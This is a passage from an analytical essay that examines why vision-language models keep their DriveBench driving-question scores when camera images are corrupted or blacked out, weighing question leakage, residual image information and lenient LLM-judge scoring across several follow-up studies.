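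In VRU-Accident, which covers accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, both numbers are high. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options with the correct answer in view, much as Gemini did at Zoox, so some leakage is unsurprising. But the models gained almost 16 points from the video, so a model can score high without pictures and still benefit from them.

By these averages, DriveBench's perception questions resemble TrafficQA, where Korkut and colleagues found the strongest evidence of dependence on the video, but the averages are misleading because the models differ so much. GPT-4o has a Blind Gap of 26.2 and a Visual Gain of −0.5, while Qwen2-VL 72B has a Blind Gap of −9.8 and a Visual Gain of 36.5.

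This split is the main problem with the view that the test explains the stable scores. All 12 models received the same questions, with the same common answer and the same coordinates, yet six kept their accuracy and six lost at least 17 points. Leaky questions let a model keep its score without pictures, but whether it does also depends on how it responds to a black picture.

Korkut and colleagues also tried to remove the leaky questions. They gave each question a score that rises when language models answer it correctly and confidently without the video, and falls when the video makes VLMs more confident in the right answer. Keeping only low-scoring questions left 836 of MM-AU's 2,453. On those, a VLM not used in the filtering had a Blind Gap of 10.4, down from 25.7, and a Visual Gain of 7.4, up from −0.2. Some of this improvement comes from the filtering method itself, because it keeps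 questions on which the video helped similar models.

They compared this with a simpler rule from *MIRAGE*, which drops every question that a model answers correctly without the video. They report that the simpler rule gave Visual Gains of −19.9 on MM-AU and −10.7 on VRU-Accident, and conclude that it throws away questions for which the video is useful. But applying their own formula to the accuracies in the same table gives gains of about +8.6 and +30.6, both higher than with their method. The simpler rule leaves fewer questions, though, and part of its gain comes automatically from removing the questions that models find easiest without video.

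Any filter that removes questions answerable from the text alone goes out of date as models improve. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, tested leading models on three general video benchmarks without the videos. On VideoMME, whose designers had tried to exclude such questions, GPT-4o scored 47.0%, GPT-5 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

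They conclude that 40–60% of the questions in such benchmarks can be answered from text alone. This estimate is somewhat high because it counts lucky guesses. If Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer some questions from the text and guessed at random on the rest, it would need to answer about 44% from the text to score 58.2%. For GPT-4o, the figure is about 29%. The increase from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro is still large, and both models were given the same questions.

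### When a guess is knowledge of traffic

Zhang and colleagues list several ways in which models answer questions without using the video, one of which is relying on knowledge about the world. For example, a model can correctly answer "a rope" when asked what a person climbing down a cliff relies on for support, though this is a shortcut on a test of video understanding.

The same defense applies to driving. Most vehicles are going straight, and a driver who glimpses a car through fog is right to assume that it will probably keep going straight. Xie and colleagues accepted part of this argument when they kept "Going ahead" as the most common answer. If a model must choose an option when the picture is black, the most common answer is the best choice without other clues. By that standard, LLaVA-1.5, which scored a constant 50%, responded more sensibly to a black picture than Qwen2-VL 72B,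 which scored 23.5%, unless the larger model was declining to answer.

Knowing how rarely cars turn in real traffic can lower a model's score on DriveBench. Suppose a blurred view of a car is five times as likely if the car is turning as if it is going straight. On a road where 90% of cars go straight, this view raises the chance of a turn from 10% to 36%, so "Going ahead" is still the better answer. In DriveBench, where half of the objects are turning, the same view raises the chance from 50% to 83%, so a turn is the better answer. A model with realistic expectations about traffic would answer "Going ahead" and usually be wrong, and it would appear to have ignored the picture.

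The defense is weaker when some mistakes are more serious than others. If 90% of vehicles go straight, a model that always predicts "straight" will be 90% accurate but miss every turning car, including those that cut across the ego vehicle's path, which a driver most needs to know about. A model can use general knowledge to estimate how likely a car is to turn, but it needs the image to identify which cars are turning.

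## The view that the models do see and that damaged frames still hold information

Another explanation for the stable scores is that the models do use the pictures, which still hold enough information after corruption to answer most questions. Under 13 of DriveBench's 15 corruptions, every camera still provides some picture. A picture that is too bright or heavily compressed usually still shows where the road goes and where most of the cars are. People answered 80% of the perception questions correctly in snow, in rain and with motion blur, so they could evidently use the damaged pictures.

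### Corrupted frames compared with black ones

A model that ignored its images would score the same with corrupted frames as with black ones. On the prediction and behavior tasks, several models did much better with corrupted frames. The table uses the judge scores that Xie and colleagues published to show how many points these models lost compared with clean images. The last column gives the share of the images' contribution that survived the corruption:

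share kept = (corrupted score − black score) / (clean score − black score)

| Task | Model | Points lost, corrupted | Points lost, black | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Qwen2-VL 72B | 5.9 | 43.8 | 87% |
| | Phi-3.5 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 83% |
| | DriveLM-Agent | 4.6 | 39.6 | 88% |
| | Oryx | 1.5 | 35.4 | 96% |
| Behavior | LLaVA-NeXT | 8.7 | 36.2 | 76% |
| | InternVL2 | 13.8 | 34.4 | 60% |
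| | DriveLM-Agent | 2.4 | 15.0 | 84% |
| | Qwen2-VL 72B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 87% |

The models did much better with corrupted frames than with black images. The questions were the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from the frames. This reasoning doesn't apply to models such as GPT-4o, whose scores barely fell even with black images.

However, the models may have used the foggy frames only to tell that a picture was present. A black image is easy to recognize as useless, so a model may decline to answer and get a low score. Given a foggy image, the same model may describe a typical street and score much higher.

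The results for dropped frames fit this explanation fairly well. Frame Lost probably blacked out about five of the six cameras, but Oryx still kept 90% of what the images added to its prediction score, and Qwen2-VL 72B kept 67%. Prediction questions are about the whole scene, so a model that relied on the details should have lost more. One surviving picture may have contained enough information for a good answer, or it may only have prompted the model to answer.

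Giving the models a clean picture from a different drive would help separate these explanations. A model that uses what its pictures show should do badly when shown the wrong street, while a model that only needs some picture should do about as well as before. None of DriveBench's 17 conditions includes this test.

The multiple-choice perception questions raise the same doubt. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 60.0% on clean images and 36.5 points less on black ones, but it could have scored 50% on either by always choosing "Going Ahead". Only 10 of the lost points were above that level, and the other 26.5 were below it. For Oryx, only one of the 32 lost points was above 50%. This is a rough measure, because a model can recognize some turns correctly but lose those points by misjudging cars that are going straight.

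DriveLM-Agent's behavior answers are better evidence that a model can use damaged pictures. Black images reduced its accuracy from 44.0% to about the level of guessing, but corrupted images lowered its judge score on the same questions by only 2.4 points. If the model had trained on these keyframes, it may have recognized the scenes instead of working out the car's speed, but it would still have to see part of a scene to recognize it through fog.

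### What GPT-4o found in damaged pictures

The January version of the paper by Xie and colleagues includes answers in which GPT-4o seems to describe what is in a damaged image. For a darkened scene, it mentioned the low light and identified a bus and a pedestrian. Xie and colleagues call this resilience. A model could easily guess that a city scene contains a pedestrian without seeing one, but a bus is harder to guess.

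In the Frame Lost example, GPT-4o reported trucks in the front, front-left, front-right and back-right images, a pedestrian in front, and road signs to the back right. It listed nothing from the back or back-left cameras, so it missed the black pickup truck and black SUV that the reference answer places behind the ego vehicle. A model describing a typical street might well have put a car behind the ego vehicle, so the omission suggests that GPT-4o was working from the images it still had.

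With motion blur, GPT-4o answered that the ego vehicle was steering slightly to the left and driving fast. Xie and colleagues write that it tends to predict "driving fast" because of the blur. A model that ignored its pictures would not have this tendency, so it is evidence that GPT-4o uses them. The corruption is meant to imitate the blur in pictures taken from a fast car. But using a damaged picture can lead to mistakes, because a program added this blur afterward and would add the same blur to a picture from a parked car.

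In the printed example, the answer happened to be right. The judge gave it 100 points and wrote that it exactly matched the correct answer. On another question about the same scene, GPT-4o described a vehicle moving from the left side of the picture toward the center, concluded that the vehicle was turning left, and got 0 points.

These examples show that GPT-4o can use a damaged picture, but not how often it does, because Xie and colleagues chose them and don't report how often the model answered "fast" with and without blur.

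### DriveRX and other newer models

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveRX*, ran DriveBench's clean and corrupted sets on newer models and on DriveRX, a driving model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model gives several answers to each question and the training makes the better ones more likely. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the training used the score relative to the other answers in the group:

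advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The DriveRX team trained their model on about 6,000 samples from DriveLM and excluded everything that appears in DriveBench, so it didn't see the test questions in this training. DriveLM-Agent may have seen them in its own. The table shows judge scores with clean and then corrupted images. Align-DS-V is the model DriveRX was trained from. The last row also includes four smaller models that the team tested.

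| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-DS-V | 31.4 → 27.8 | 41.5 → 37.9 | 51.2 → 57.7 | 50.5 → 41.0 |
| DriveRX | 32.9 → 29.9 | 52.2 → 48.3 | 78.6 → 75.5 | 62.0 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37.6 → 32.3 | 54.9 → 50.5 | 77.2 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 51.7 |
| InternVL3 78B | 39.4 → 35.6 | 50.9 → 49.7 | 82.2 → 78.4 | 50.7 → 52.0 |
| Mean of eight newer models | 33.7 → 30.1 | 46.8 → 45.1 | 67.0 → 64.5 | 51.1 → 47.6 |

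Diao and colleagues present DriveRX's score of 55.24 on behavior, the highest on that task with corrupted images, as evidence of robustness. That score would be evidence that the model used the damaged images only if it scored much lower without them. In the original test, GPT-4o scored 50.03 on behavior with black images. Diao and colleagues didn't test any model with black images, so readers can't tell how much of the 55.24 came from the images.

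The points that DriveRX lost are better evidence that it uses the images. The questions stayed the same, so unless its 6.8-point drop on behavior was due to chance, the damage to the images affected its answers. By this reasoning, the newer models may depend on the images somewhat more than the 12 original ones, because on average they lost more points on every task except prediction.

The same table has new scores for GPT-4o, but Diao and colleagues probably retested it only on clean images and calculated the corrupted scores by subtracting the losses reported in the original paper. On prediction, planning and behavior, GPT-4o's clean scores are 0.98, 9.07 and 9.64 points higher than in the original test, and its corrupted scores are higher by exactly the same amounts. Increases from separate runs would be very unlikely to match to a hundredth of a point on three tasks. On perception, this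 calculation gives a corrupted score of 41.39, but the table has 45.39, probably because of a typing error. The higher figure makes GPT-4o appear to get better at perception when its images are damaged.

Diao and colleagues also argue that perception scores depend on the image encoder, which would mean that the models use the images. Training raised DriveRX's clean score by 11.5 points on behavior but only 1.5 on perception, and they attribute the small perception gain to its old encoder. The 78-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, which has a large encoder, scored 39.44 on perception, while the 8-billion version, which has a small one, scored 33.21. But the larger version also has a larger language model. Three other models that share one encoder scored between 28.64 and 34.44, a range almost as wide as the gap between the two InternVL3 versions.

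### DriveAgent-R1 with and without its images

In *DriveAgent-R1*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a driving model without images, but not on DriveBench. DriveAgent-R1 has 3 billion parameters and starts with the front camera's picture. If it needs more information, it can fetch another camera's picture, zoom in, estimate distances or run an object detector.

On DriveBench, it scored 34.07 on perception, about twice DriveLM-Agent's 16.85, but lower than DriveLM-Agent on prediction and planning. Zheng and colleagues write that the perception result confirms the tools capture visual details other models often miss. But GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 7B both scored above 35 on perception with black images, so a model can reach 34 without any visual information. Zheng and colleagues report no DriveBench scores with corrupted or black images.

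For the test without images, they used 1,500 samples from their own collection of unusual and difficult driving situations. The model received the car's speed and navigation instructions as text. It had to plan the next eight seconds as four actions, each combining one of four speed commands with one of three directions. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of DriveAgent-R1 and versions with fewer or no tools.

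| Version | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front picture only | 42.70 | 39.64 | 3.06 |
| Surrounding pictures supplied at once | 43.10 | 39.01 | 4.09 |
| Can fetch other pictures | 44.39 | 38.78 | 5.61 |
| All tools | 45.42 | 38.24 | 7.18 |

DriveAgent-R1 kept 84% of its accuracy without images, presumably because speed and navigation already narrow down what a car will do next. The images still mattered a good deal, since they closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's score without images and the 49.29% that people scored on the same test.

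Zheng and colleagues conclude that the tools make the model rely more on vision. Compared with the version that had only the front picture, DriveAgent-R1 scored 2.7 points higher with images and 1.4 points lower without them. But this means about a third of the increase in the gap between scores with and without images comes from doing worse without them.

### The RoboSense competition

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with 143 registered teams and five tracks, one of which built on DriveBench. Teams in that track answered driving questions in two phases, and the second counted for 80% of the final score. Wu and Luo, the second-placed team, report in *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (2025) that the first phase used clean images. The second used corrupted images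 from a different dataset and added questions about the type of corruption.

| Team | Model and approach | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQL | InternVL3 8B, further trained | 63.41 | 60.40 | 61.00 |
| UCAS-CSU | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, special prompts | 66.14 | 56.75 | 58.63 |
| AutoRobots | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, further trained | 57.17 | 58.35 | 58.11 |
| CVML | Qwen2.5-VL 32B, prompts with scene data | 59.38 | 52.89 | 54.19 |
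| UQMM | Senna-VLM, further trained | 53.33 | 54.07 | 53.92 |
| Organizers' baseline | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.50 | 43.70 | 43.50 |

The winning team, TQL, trained its model on answers generated by a larger model, joined the six camera images in a fixed order, and combined the answers of several trained models by voting. UQMM included DriveBench's corrupted images in its training data.

Three of the six entries in the table scored higher in the phase with damaged images. The questions also changed between phases, so the higher scores don't prove that these entries could see despite the damage. On the multiple-choice perception questions, the baseline rose from 75.5% to 78.6%, while TQL fell from 92.45% to 53.06%. Neither change can be attributed to the corruption without a set of questions common to both phases.

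The competition had no blind test, but results on the prediction questions suggest what one might have found. The baseline got 59.2% of them right in the first phase, and so did UQMM, which used a different model. The fourth-placed team, from the Korean university KAIST, experimented with the baseline model in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025). The model scored the same 59.2% with zero, five or ten sample answers, and with or without earlier frames. In the second phase, it scored 61.56% with plain pictures and the same with each of four kinds of added hints.

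The published percentages fit 522 prediction questions in the first phase and 861 in the second, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The model probably gave the same answer every time. If so, a team could get 61.56% right in the phase with damaged images without using the images. Among the five winning teams, only TQL and UQMM did better.

Wu and Luo's experiments give the strongest support from the competition that damaged pictures hold enough information. They sorted the questions by type and wrote separate instructions for each, with rules about the cameras and a few worked examples, but didn't train a model. When a question was about a particular object, they marked it with a magenta cross and added a close-up. On clean images, the close-ups and an explanation of the coordinates together raised the average score from 53.79 to 60.84.

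On corrupted images, choosing earlier frames to suit the type of question raised perception accuracy from 93.88% to 98.98%, or about five more correct answers out of 98. Accuracy rose more on prediction questions, such as whether an object will enter the ego vehicle's path. It went from 67.83% to 95.47% after Wu and Luo told the model to consider both outcomes before choosing.

A score of 95% is far above what giving the same answer every time would achieve, so the model must have had most of the information it needed, though some of it may have been in the text. The question includes the camera's name, and Wu and Luo's instructions include the rule that anything in a back camera is always behind the car. An object behind the car is usually not in its path. Wu and Luo didn't repeat the test without images. Their team scored only 51.45% on prediction on the official leaderboard, so the 95%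 doesn't come from the ranked entry.

### What the 96% measures

Yu and colleagues, who competed as CVML, write that their system "maintains 96% accuracy under severe visual corruption". They don't define this figure. Their best overall score in the corrupted phase was 67.37 in their own paper and 52.89 on the official leaderboard.

Two results in their tables are close to 96%. One version scored 96.15% on naming the type of corruption, which they call "corruption robustness" elsewhere in the paper, and the final system scored 96.94% on the multiple-choice perception questions. The first is the more likely source of the claim because it rounds to 96%, although they list that version among their failures. Kong and colleagues repeat the claim as robustness "exceeding 96%", but their leaderboard gives the team 90.38% on naming corruptions and 58.16% on perception. A model can recognize fog without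 identifying any cars in it, so the naming score doesn't measure how well the model understands a damaged scene.

The 96.94% doesn't measure sight alone either, because Yu and colleagues gave the model a description of the scene from the nuScenes annotations, which aren't affected by corrupting the pictures. The prompt listed the surrounding objects' types, positions and distances, and whether they were moving. It also included the ego vehicle's speed and heading. Yu and colleagues told the model that it must rely on the list and that no other objects existed. They also drew 3D boxes around objects in the pictures, and a box can show which way a car is facing even when the car itself is invisible.

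With these annotations and task-specific instructions, perception accuracy rose from 68.37% to 96.94%. A car driving through real fog would have no such annotations. Yu and colleagues could have tested how much the camera images contributed by keeping the text and blacking out the images. A second run with the boxes drawn on black images would have separated the effect of the boxes from the effect of the scene behind them.

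## Whether the scoring can tell a seen answer from a guessed one

Most of the evidence that scores stayed stable comes from the judge score, and Xie and colleagues write that they based their conclusions mainly on it. But the judge may give a guess as many points as an answer based on the images. If so, a model could answer from clean images, guess when the images are black, and get the same score both times.

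Xie and colleagues make part of this argument themselves when they criticize current metrics, saying that the judge can miss invented answers. This problem also weakens their own evidence, because the worse a judge is at detecting guesses, the less its stable scores show about whether a model used its images.

### How a guess earns 75 points out of 100

For each multiple-choice perception answer, the judge fills in a score sheet with five criteria.

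| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50 | Choosing the right option (all or nothing) |
| Object | 10 | Identifying the object and describing it, for example by its color |
| Location | 15 | Saying where the object is, what affects its visibility and what else in the traffic matters |
| Environment | 15 | Considering conditions such as weather or sensor limitations |
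| Clarity | 10 | Clear logic and correct grammar |

An answer without an explanation gets no points for the last four criteria. A wrong option with an excellent explanation can get up to 50 points. A model that declines to choose gets no points for correctness.

Xie and colleagues print the score sheets for four replies to the question about the object at (0.5443, 0.5639) in the back camera. All four correctly chose "Going ahead".

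| Model | Image | Correctness | Object | Location | Environment | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Clean | 50 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | Bit Error | 50 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Clean | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Black | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 75 |

Qwen2-VL's reply to the black image didn't say what the object was or mention weather or lighting, yet it got half the points for the object and two thirds of the points for the environment. The judge wrote that the answer was "based on the visual description of a gray car". The reply doesn't mention a car or any color, so the judge must have taken the gray car from the description in its own prompt.

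The judge did better with GPT-4o. It scored the reply 20 points lower when the corruption had destroyed the object in the image, and Xie and colleagues present this as a case where the judge detected the difference. But GPT-4o's guess still scored five points higher than Qwen2-VL's answer from a clean picture. The judge seems to reward detail, and a model may give more detail when it can see, but a fluent model can also supply detail without seeing anything.

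### What the judge receives

The judge's prompt for these questions contains the question, the correct option, the model's reply and a short description of the object from the dataset. It doesn't include the image or indicate whether the one the model received was clean, foggy or black. If a reply mentions lane markings, the judge can't check whether they exist. It also has no good basis for awarding the 20 points that depend on visibility and environmental conditions.

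For open-ended perception questions, the judge gets even less information, with only the reply and the reference answer to compare. These questions ask for the important objects in the scene, but the printed rubric gives 40 points for actions and motion, 30 for context and awareness, and 30 for clarity, brevity and grammar. None of its six criteria directly covers whether the objects in the reply are in the scene. In the Frame Lost example, GPT-4o got 60 points for naming visible objects, while LLaVA-NeXT got 58 for a list that Xie and colleagues say included invented ones.

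Those examples may not represent the main test. The same four models have identical points on every criterion in the Water Splash example, so either the judge scores very coarsely or someone reused the numbers. DriveLM-Agent got 40 points in both examples but averages about 11 on such questions, which would be hard to do on a rubric with 30 points for clear and grammatical writing.

The human answers are a check on whether the judge followed its instructions. People chose an option without explaining it, so their perception score should be exactly half their accuracy. It is in four of the 16 conditions they were tested in. In the other 12, it is more than half, by as much as five points in snow, so the judge apparently gave points for explanations that didn't exist.

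A similar calculation for the models reveals larger problems. Each correct option should contribute 50 points, so subtracting half the accuracy from the judge score leaves the average number of points for explanations:

explanation points = judge score − accuracy / 2

The result should be between 0 and 50.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 13.1 | 9.5 |
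| InternVL2 | 18.4 | 40.7 |
| Oryx | −7.5 | 11.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5.5 | −13.1 |

The negative numbers are impossible under the rubric. LLaVA-NeXT chose the right option for 34.5% of the questions with black images, which should have given it at least 17.25 points, but its judge score was 4.20. Either the judge did not apply the rubric or it marked different answers as correct than the accuracy count did.

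InternVL2's score of 40.7 is possible but implausible, because it would mean the model's explanations of black images were more than twice as good as its explanations of clean ones. The judge may have accepted answers that were counted as wrong or unreadable when accuracy was calculated. If those answers were correct, the reported 33-point fall in InternVL2's accuracy is overstated. Checking this would require the model's individual replies, not just the published totals.

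### One answer, three scores

Xie and colleagues tested how much the judge's prompt matters by having the judge score the same reply with the same rubric but different amounts of other information. The question asked what the ego vehicle could do given an object in the back camera. The model described a large truck blocking part of the road and advised slowing down or stopping. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed because there was no safety issue.

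| Information in the prompt | Action (40) | Reasoning (20) | Probability (15) | Context and safety (15) | Clarity (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and reply | 35 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 86 |
| Question added | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 65 |
| Object description added | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 60 |

Most of the drop came from adding the question. This makes sense, because the question names the back camera, and a car seldom needs to stop for something behind it. The lower scores are also more accurate, since the reply contradicted the reference. But even when the judge had all the information, it gave half the action points to a plan to stop when the right action was to keep going.

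In another example, the reply correctly recommended keeping the current speed, as the reference did, and listed stopping and changing lanes as less likely options. The judge gave it 92 points when told only to compare it with the reference, and 73 when given the rubric, the question and the object description. With the fuller prompt, the correct plan scored only 13 points more than the wrong one, which got 60. That is a small difference for getting the action right, though the comparison is rough because the two replies answered different questions.

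Xie and colleagues also compared prompts across many replies and found that scores varied more when the judge had more information, which they treat as an improvement. But more varied scores are useful only if better answers score higher, and they didn't compare the judge's scores for these replies with human ratings.

### Word overlap rewards the template

ROUGE-L doesn't need a judge, but it measures wording. In its simplest form, it is

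ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the number of words in the longest shared series, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts.

The reference answer about keeping the same speed is 24 words long. If a model copied it but replaced "keep going at the same speed" with "brake suddenly", the reply would share 18 of its 20 words with the reference and score 0.82. A correct 150-word reply could score at most 0.28, even if it contained the whole reference.

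This favors DriveLM-Agent, which learned the form of the reference answers in training. Xie and colleagues report that it scores about 0.55 on ROUGE-L, while other models score around 0.2 even when their judge scores differ widely. They conclude that the model mostly learned the answer template from training on DriveLM. The table shows both measures for planning, with ROUGE-L multiplied by 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L, clean | ROUGE-L, black | Judge, clean | Judge, black |
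|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.12 | 46.83 | 68.71 | 65.24 |
| GPT-4o | 6.54 | 6.42 | 75.75 | 73.21 |
| Dolphins | 12.90 | 14.82 | 52.91 | 60.98 |
| InternVL2 | 4.06 | 9.45 | 53.27 | 34.56 |

DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L score is eight times GPT-4o's, but the judge scores GPT-4o seven points higher. When InternVL2 was given black pictures instead of the camera images, its ROUGE-L score more than doubled, while its judge score fell by almost 19 points. Since a black picture can't help a model plan, the ROUGE-L increase probably reflects shorter replies or wording closer to the template.

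The judge is a better measure than word overlap because it can recognize a correct plan that is worded differently. But both scores can stay stable when the images are removed. DriveLM-Agent keeps most of its word overlap because it can still reproduce the answer template, and GPT-4o keeps its judge score because it can still write sensible driving advice.

### Plans that fit almost any scene

"Slow down and keep a safe distance" is reasonable advice on most streets, so a model can give it without knowing whether the road ahead contains a bus, a cyclist or nothing. In the January version, Xie and colleagues list "maintain a safe distance" and "be cautious" among the stock phrases that models use instead of answering from what they see.

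Such cautious advice earns high scores under the planning rubric. Only 40 of the 100 points are for the action, and the rest are for reasoning, a stated probability, attention to context and safety, and clarity. A judge without the picture has little basis for marking down caution, because it can't tell when the road is empty or when a car is following so closely that sudden braking would be dangerous.

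In one example from the supplement, a guess scored higher than an answer based on the image. The question was about an object in the back-left camera view, a motorcycle. Given the clean image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook it for a stop sign and recommended stopping. Given a black image, the model guessed that it was a pedestrian or a stationary object and recommended slowing down or stopping. The right action was to keep going at the same speed, so both answers were wrong in much the same way. The judge gave the first answer 43 points, including 10 of the 40 available for the action, and the second 77, including 30 of those 40.

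The judge's summary of the second reply refers to the presence of a pedestrian or stationary object as fact. The vague guess contained less that could be marked wrong than the definite mistake did. A model that gives a specific reading of the image can therefore score lower than one that answers in general terms.

The judge can also give dangerous advice a high score. In a dark scene where the reference answer was to turn left, GPT-4o recommended keeping its speed and preparing to steer right. Xie and colleagues say this could have caused a collision with a white sedan. The judge gave the reply 86 points, 35 of them for the action. It gave 75 points to GPT-4o's advice to slow down on an empty road, although the researchers considered that advice harmless.

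These are hand-picked examples. Several models' planning and prediction scores did drop sharply without images, so the judge can evidently tell a full answer from a poor one or a refusal. It is weaker at telling apart replies that sound equally complete, and that matters most for GPT-4o's stable scores.

To measure this weakness, the judge could score each reply twice, once against the reference answer for its own scene and once against the reference answer for a different scene with the same kind of question. If the average score fell only slightly, most of the points would be for advice that fits any scene. DriveBench doesn't include this test, which would need only the existing replies and another run of the judge.

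### A second run of the judge

GPT-4o scored 75.75 on planning with clean images in the original DriveBench test and 84.82 when Diao and colleagues tested it for the DriveRX paper. They used the same scoring prompts and reported the same judge, GPT-3.5-turbo. This 9-point difference is more than three times the 2.5 points that GPT-4o lost in the original test when the images were removed.

The difference could come from the judge, from the tested model, GPT-4o, or from some detail of the setup. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-3.5-turbo under that name, and neither team says which one it used as the judge. Diao and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while Xie and colleagues don't specify theirs. Scoring one saved set of replies several times with a specific dated version of the judge would show how much of the difference came from the scoring.

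Comparing conditions within one run is safer than comparing scores from different papers, because any general leniency in the scoring affects clean and black images alike. But Diao and colleagues' table combines scores from different runs. Its scores for LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins match the original scores to the hundredth, so Diao and colleagues evidently copied them. DriveRX's 10-point lead over DriveLM-Agent on planning could therefore be partly due to more lenient scoring in the second run.

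Diao and colleagues also compared several judges with people. Three annotators scored each of 300 answers using the rubric from DriveRX's training, and the team correlated each judge's scores with the human average. The correlation was 0.66 for GPT-3.5, 0.81 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4o, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-3.5's scores account for about 43% of the variation in human scores, and GPT-4o's for about 69%. The rubric wasn't DriveBench's, but the result suggests that a newer judge would have been noticeably better.

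### Reference answers that the pictures can't supply

Even a perfect judge depends on the reference answer. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model, Alibaba's Qwen Team and researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology criticize driving question sets in general. They write that many reference answers "cannot be inferred from the visual input alone", and that text-similarity scores measure how well a model fits the training data's wording. They also find many questions too detailed, such as an exact count of pedestrians, or too general, such as a request to describe the scene.

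They don't name DriveBench, but the first criticism probably applies to some of its planning questions. When the reference answer says to turn left, the reason may be the driver's route, which no camera shows. Even a model that reads the images perfectly can't know the route, so it loses points on clean images too. Its score then has less room to fall when the images are removed, and the drop looks small because of the question, not the model or the judge.

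*Qwen-Drive-1.0* responded by choosing benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions or a language-model judge, a partial move toward answers that a program can check. For LingoQA, a set of free-text driving questions, it replaced the official judge with another because the team found the official one lenient and inconsistent.

For their own test of driving explanations, they limited the judge to extracting the key objects and the driving decision from each explanation. An answer counts as fully correct only if both are right. Their model got the objects right 65.3% of the time, the decision 55.6% and both 41.3%. Fluency alone gets no credit, and cautious advice fails if it names the wrong object. The same approach could work for DriveBench's planning questions, since many of them already concern one tagged object that the dataset describes.

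### Accuracy without a judge

The effect also appears on questions scored without a judge, which is the best reply to doubts about the judge. GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Qwen2-VL 7B kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions when the images were black. A persuasive explanation couldn't have raised these scores.

Accuracy can't identify a guess in a single answer, since a lucky choice scores the same as an informed one. Over 200 questions, though, it can be compared with a known baseline, such as the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer. The judge score has no such baseline, because no one has published what a generic reply scores on DriveBench.

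Accuracy also shows losses that the judge score can understate. Without images, Phi-3's accuracy on these questions fell by 37 points, while its judge score fell by only 3, from 35.51 to 32.65.

Accuracy is measured only on the multiple-choice questions, and the behavior half of those is weak evidence because most models scored at chance. The evidence that doesn't depend on a judge therefore comes mainly from 200 questions about how one tagged object is moving. It supports the claim that a few models can answer such questions as well without images as with them. For the 600 planning questions, where GPT-4o's scores looked most impressive, the only alternative to the judge is word overlap.

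## Whether models notice a bad image and whether they should decline to answer

When a model can't see the object it is asked about, it can guess or decline to answer. DriveBench's accuracy score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. Xie and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether the models guess because they don't notice that the image is corrupted. The question named the corruption in the first experiment, and the model had to name it in the second.

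DriveBench concludes that the models are aware of corruption but acknowledge it only when asked directly. The results support part of this. Many models could recognize some kinds of corruption, but when the question mentioned the corruption, most of them seem to have switched to the most common answer instead of declining to answer.

### Naming the corruption in the question

In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues tested whether nine models' accuracy on perception questions changed when GPT-4 rewrote the questions to mention the corruption. Both versions were paired with images with the same corruption. With the rewritten questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.8 to 14.3 points under 14 of the 15 corruptions and rose by 0.6 points under zoom blur. LLaVA-NeXT lost 19.6 points on average, while the two LLaVA-1.5 models barely changed.

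Xie and colleagues read the replies and found that the models expressed more uncertainty. In the January version, they quote a reply about Camera Crash in which the model writes that "it is not possible to accurately determine the moving status" of the object. They don't say how many replies were like this.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the rewording. The second number in each pair is the first plus the published change.

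| Model | Average change, 15 corruptions | Fog | Bit Error | Frame Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.0 | 61.0 → 52.0 | 51.0 → 42.8 | 51.5 → 40.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −10.3 | 59.5 → 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.4 | 56.0 → 26.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | −9.3 | 59.0 → 50.0 | 57.5 → 50.6 | 57.0 → 47.7 |
| InternVL2 | −7.1 | 59.5 → 50.0 | 60.0 → 53.3 | 31.0 → 30.8 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | −6.1 | 59.5 → 50.0 | 55.5 → 48.9 | 29.5 → 40.5 |
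| Phi-3 | −4.5 | 55.0 → 50.0 | 36.0 → 53.9 | 23.5 → 31.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −0.4 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 52.2 | 50.0 → 41.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | +0.6 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 50.0 → 52.2 | 50.0 → 49.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −19.6 | 44.0 → 30.0 | 44.5 → 25.0 | 26.5 → 8.2 |

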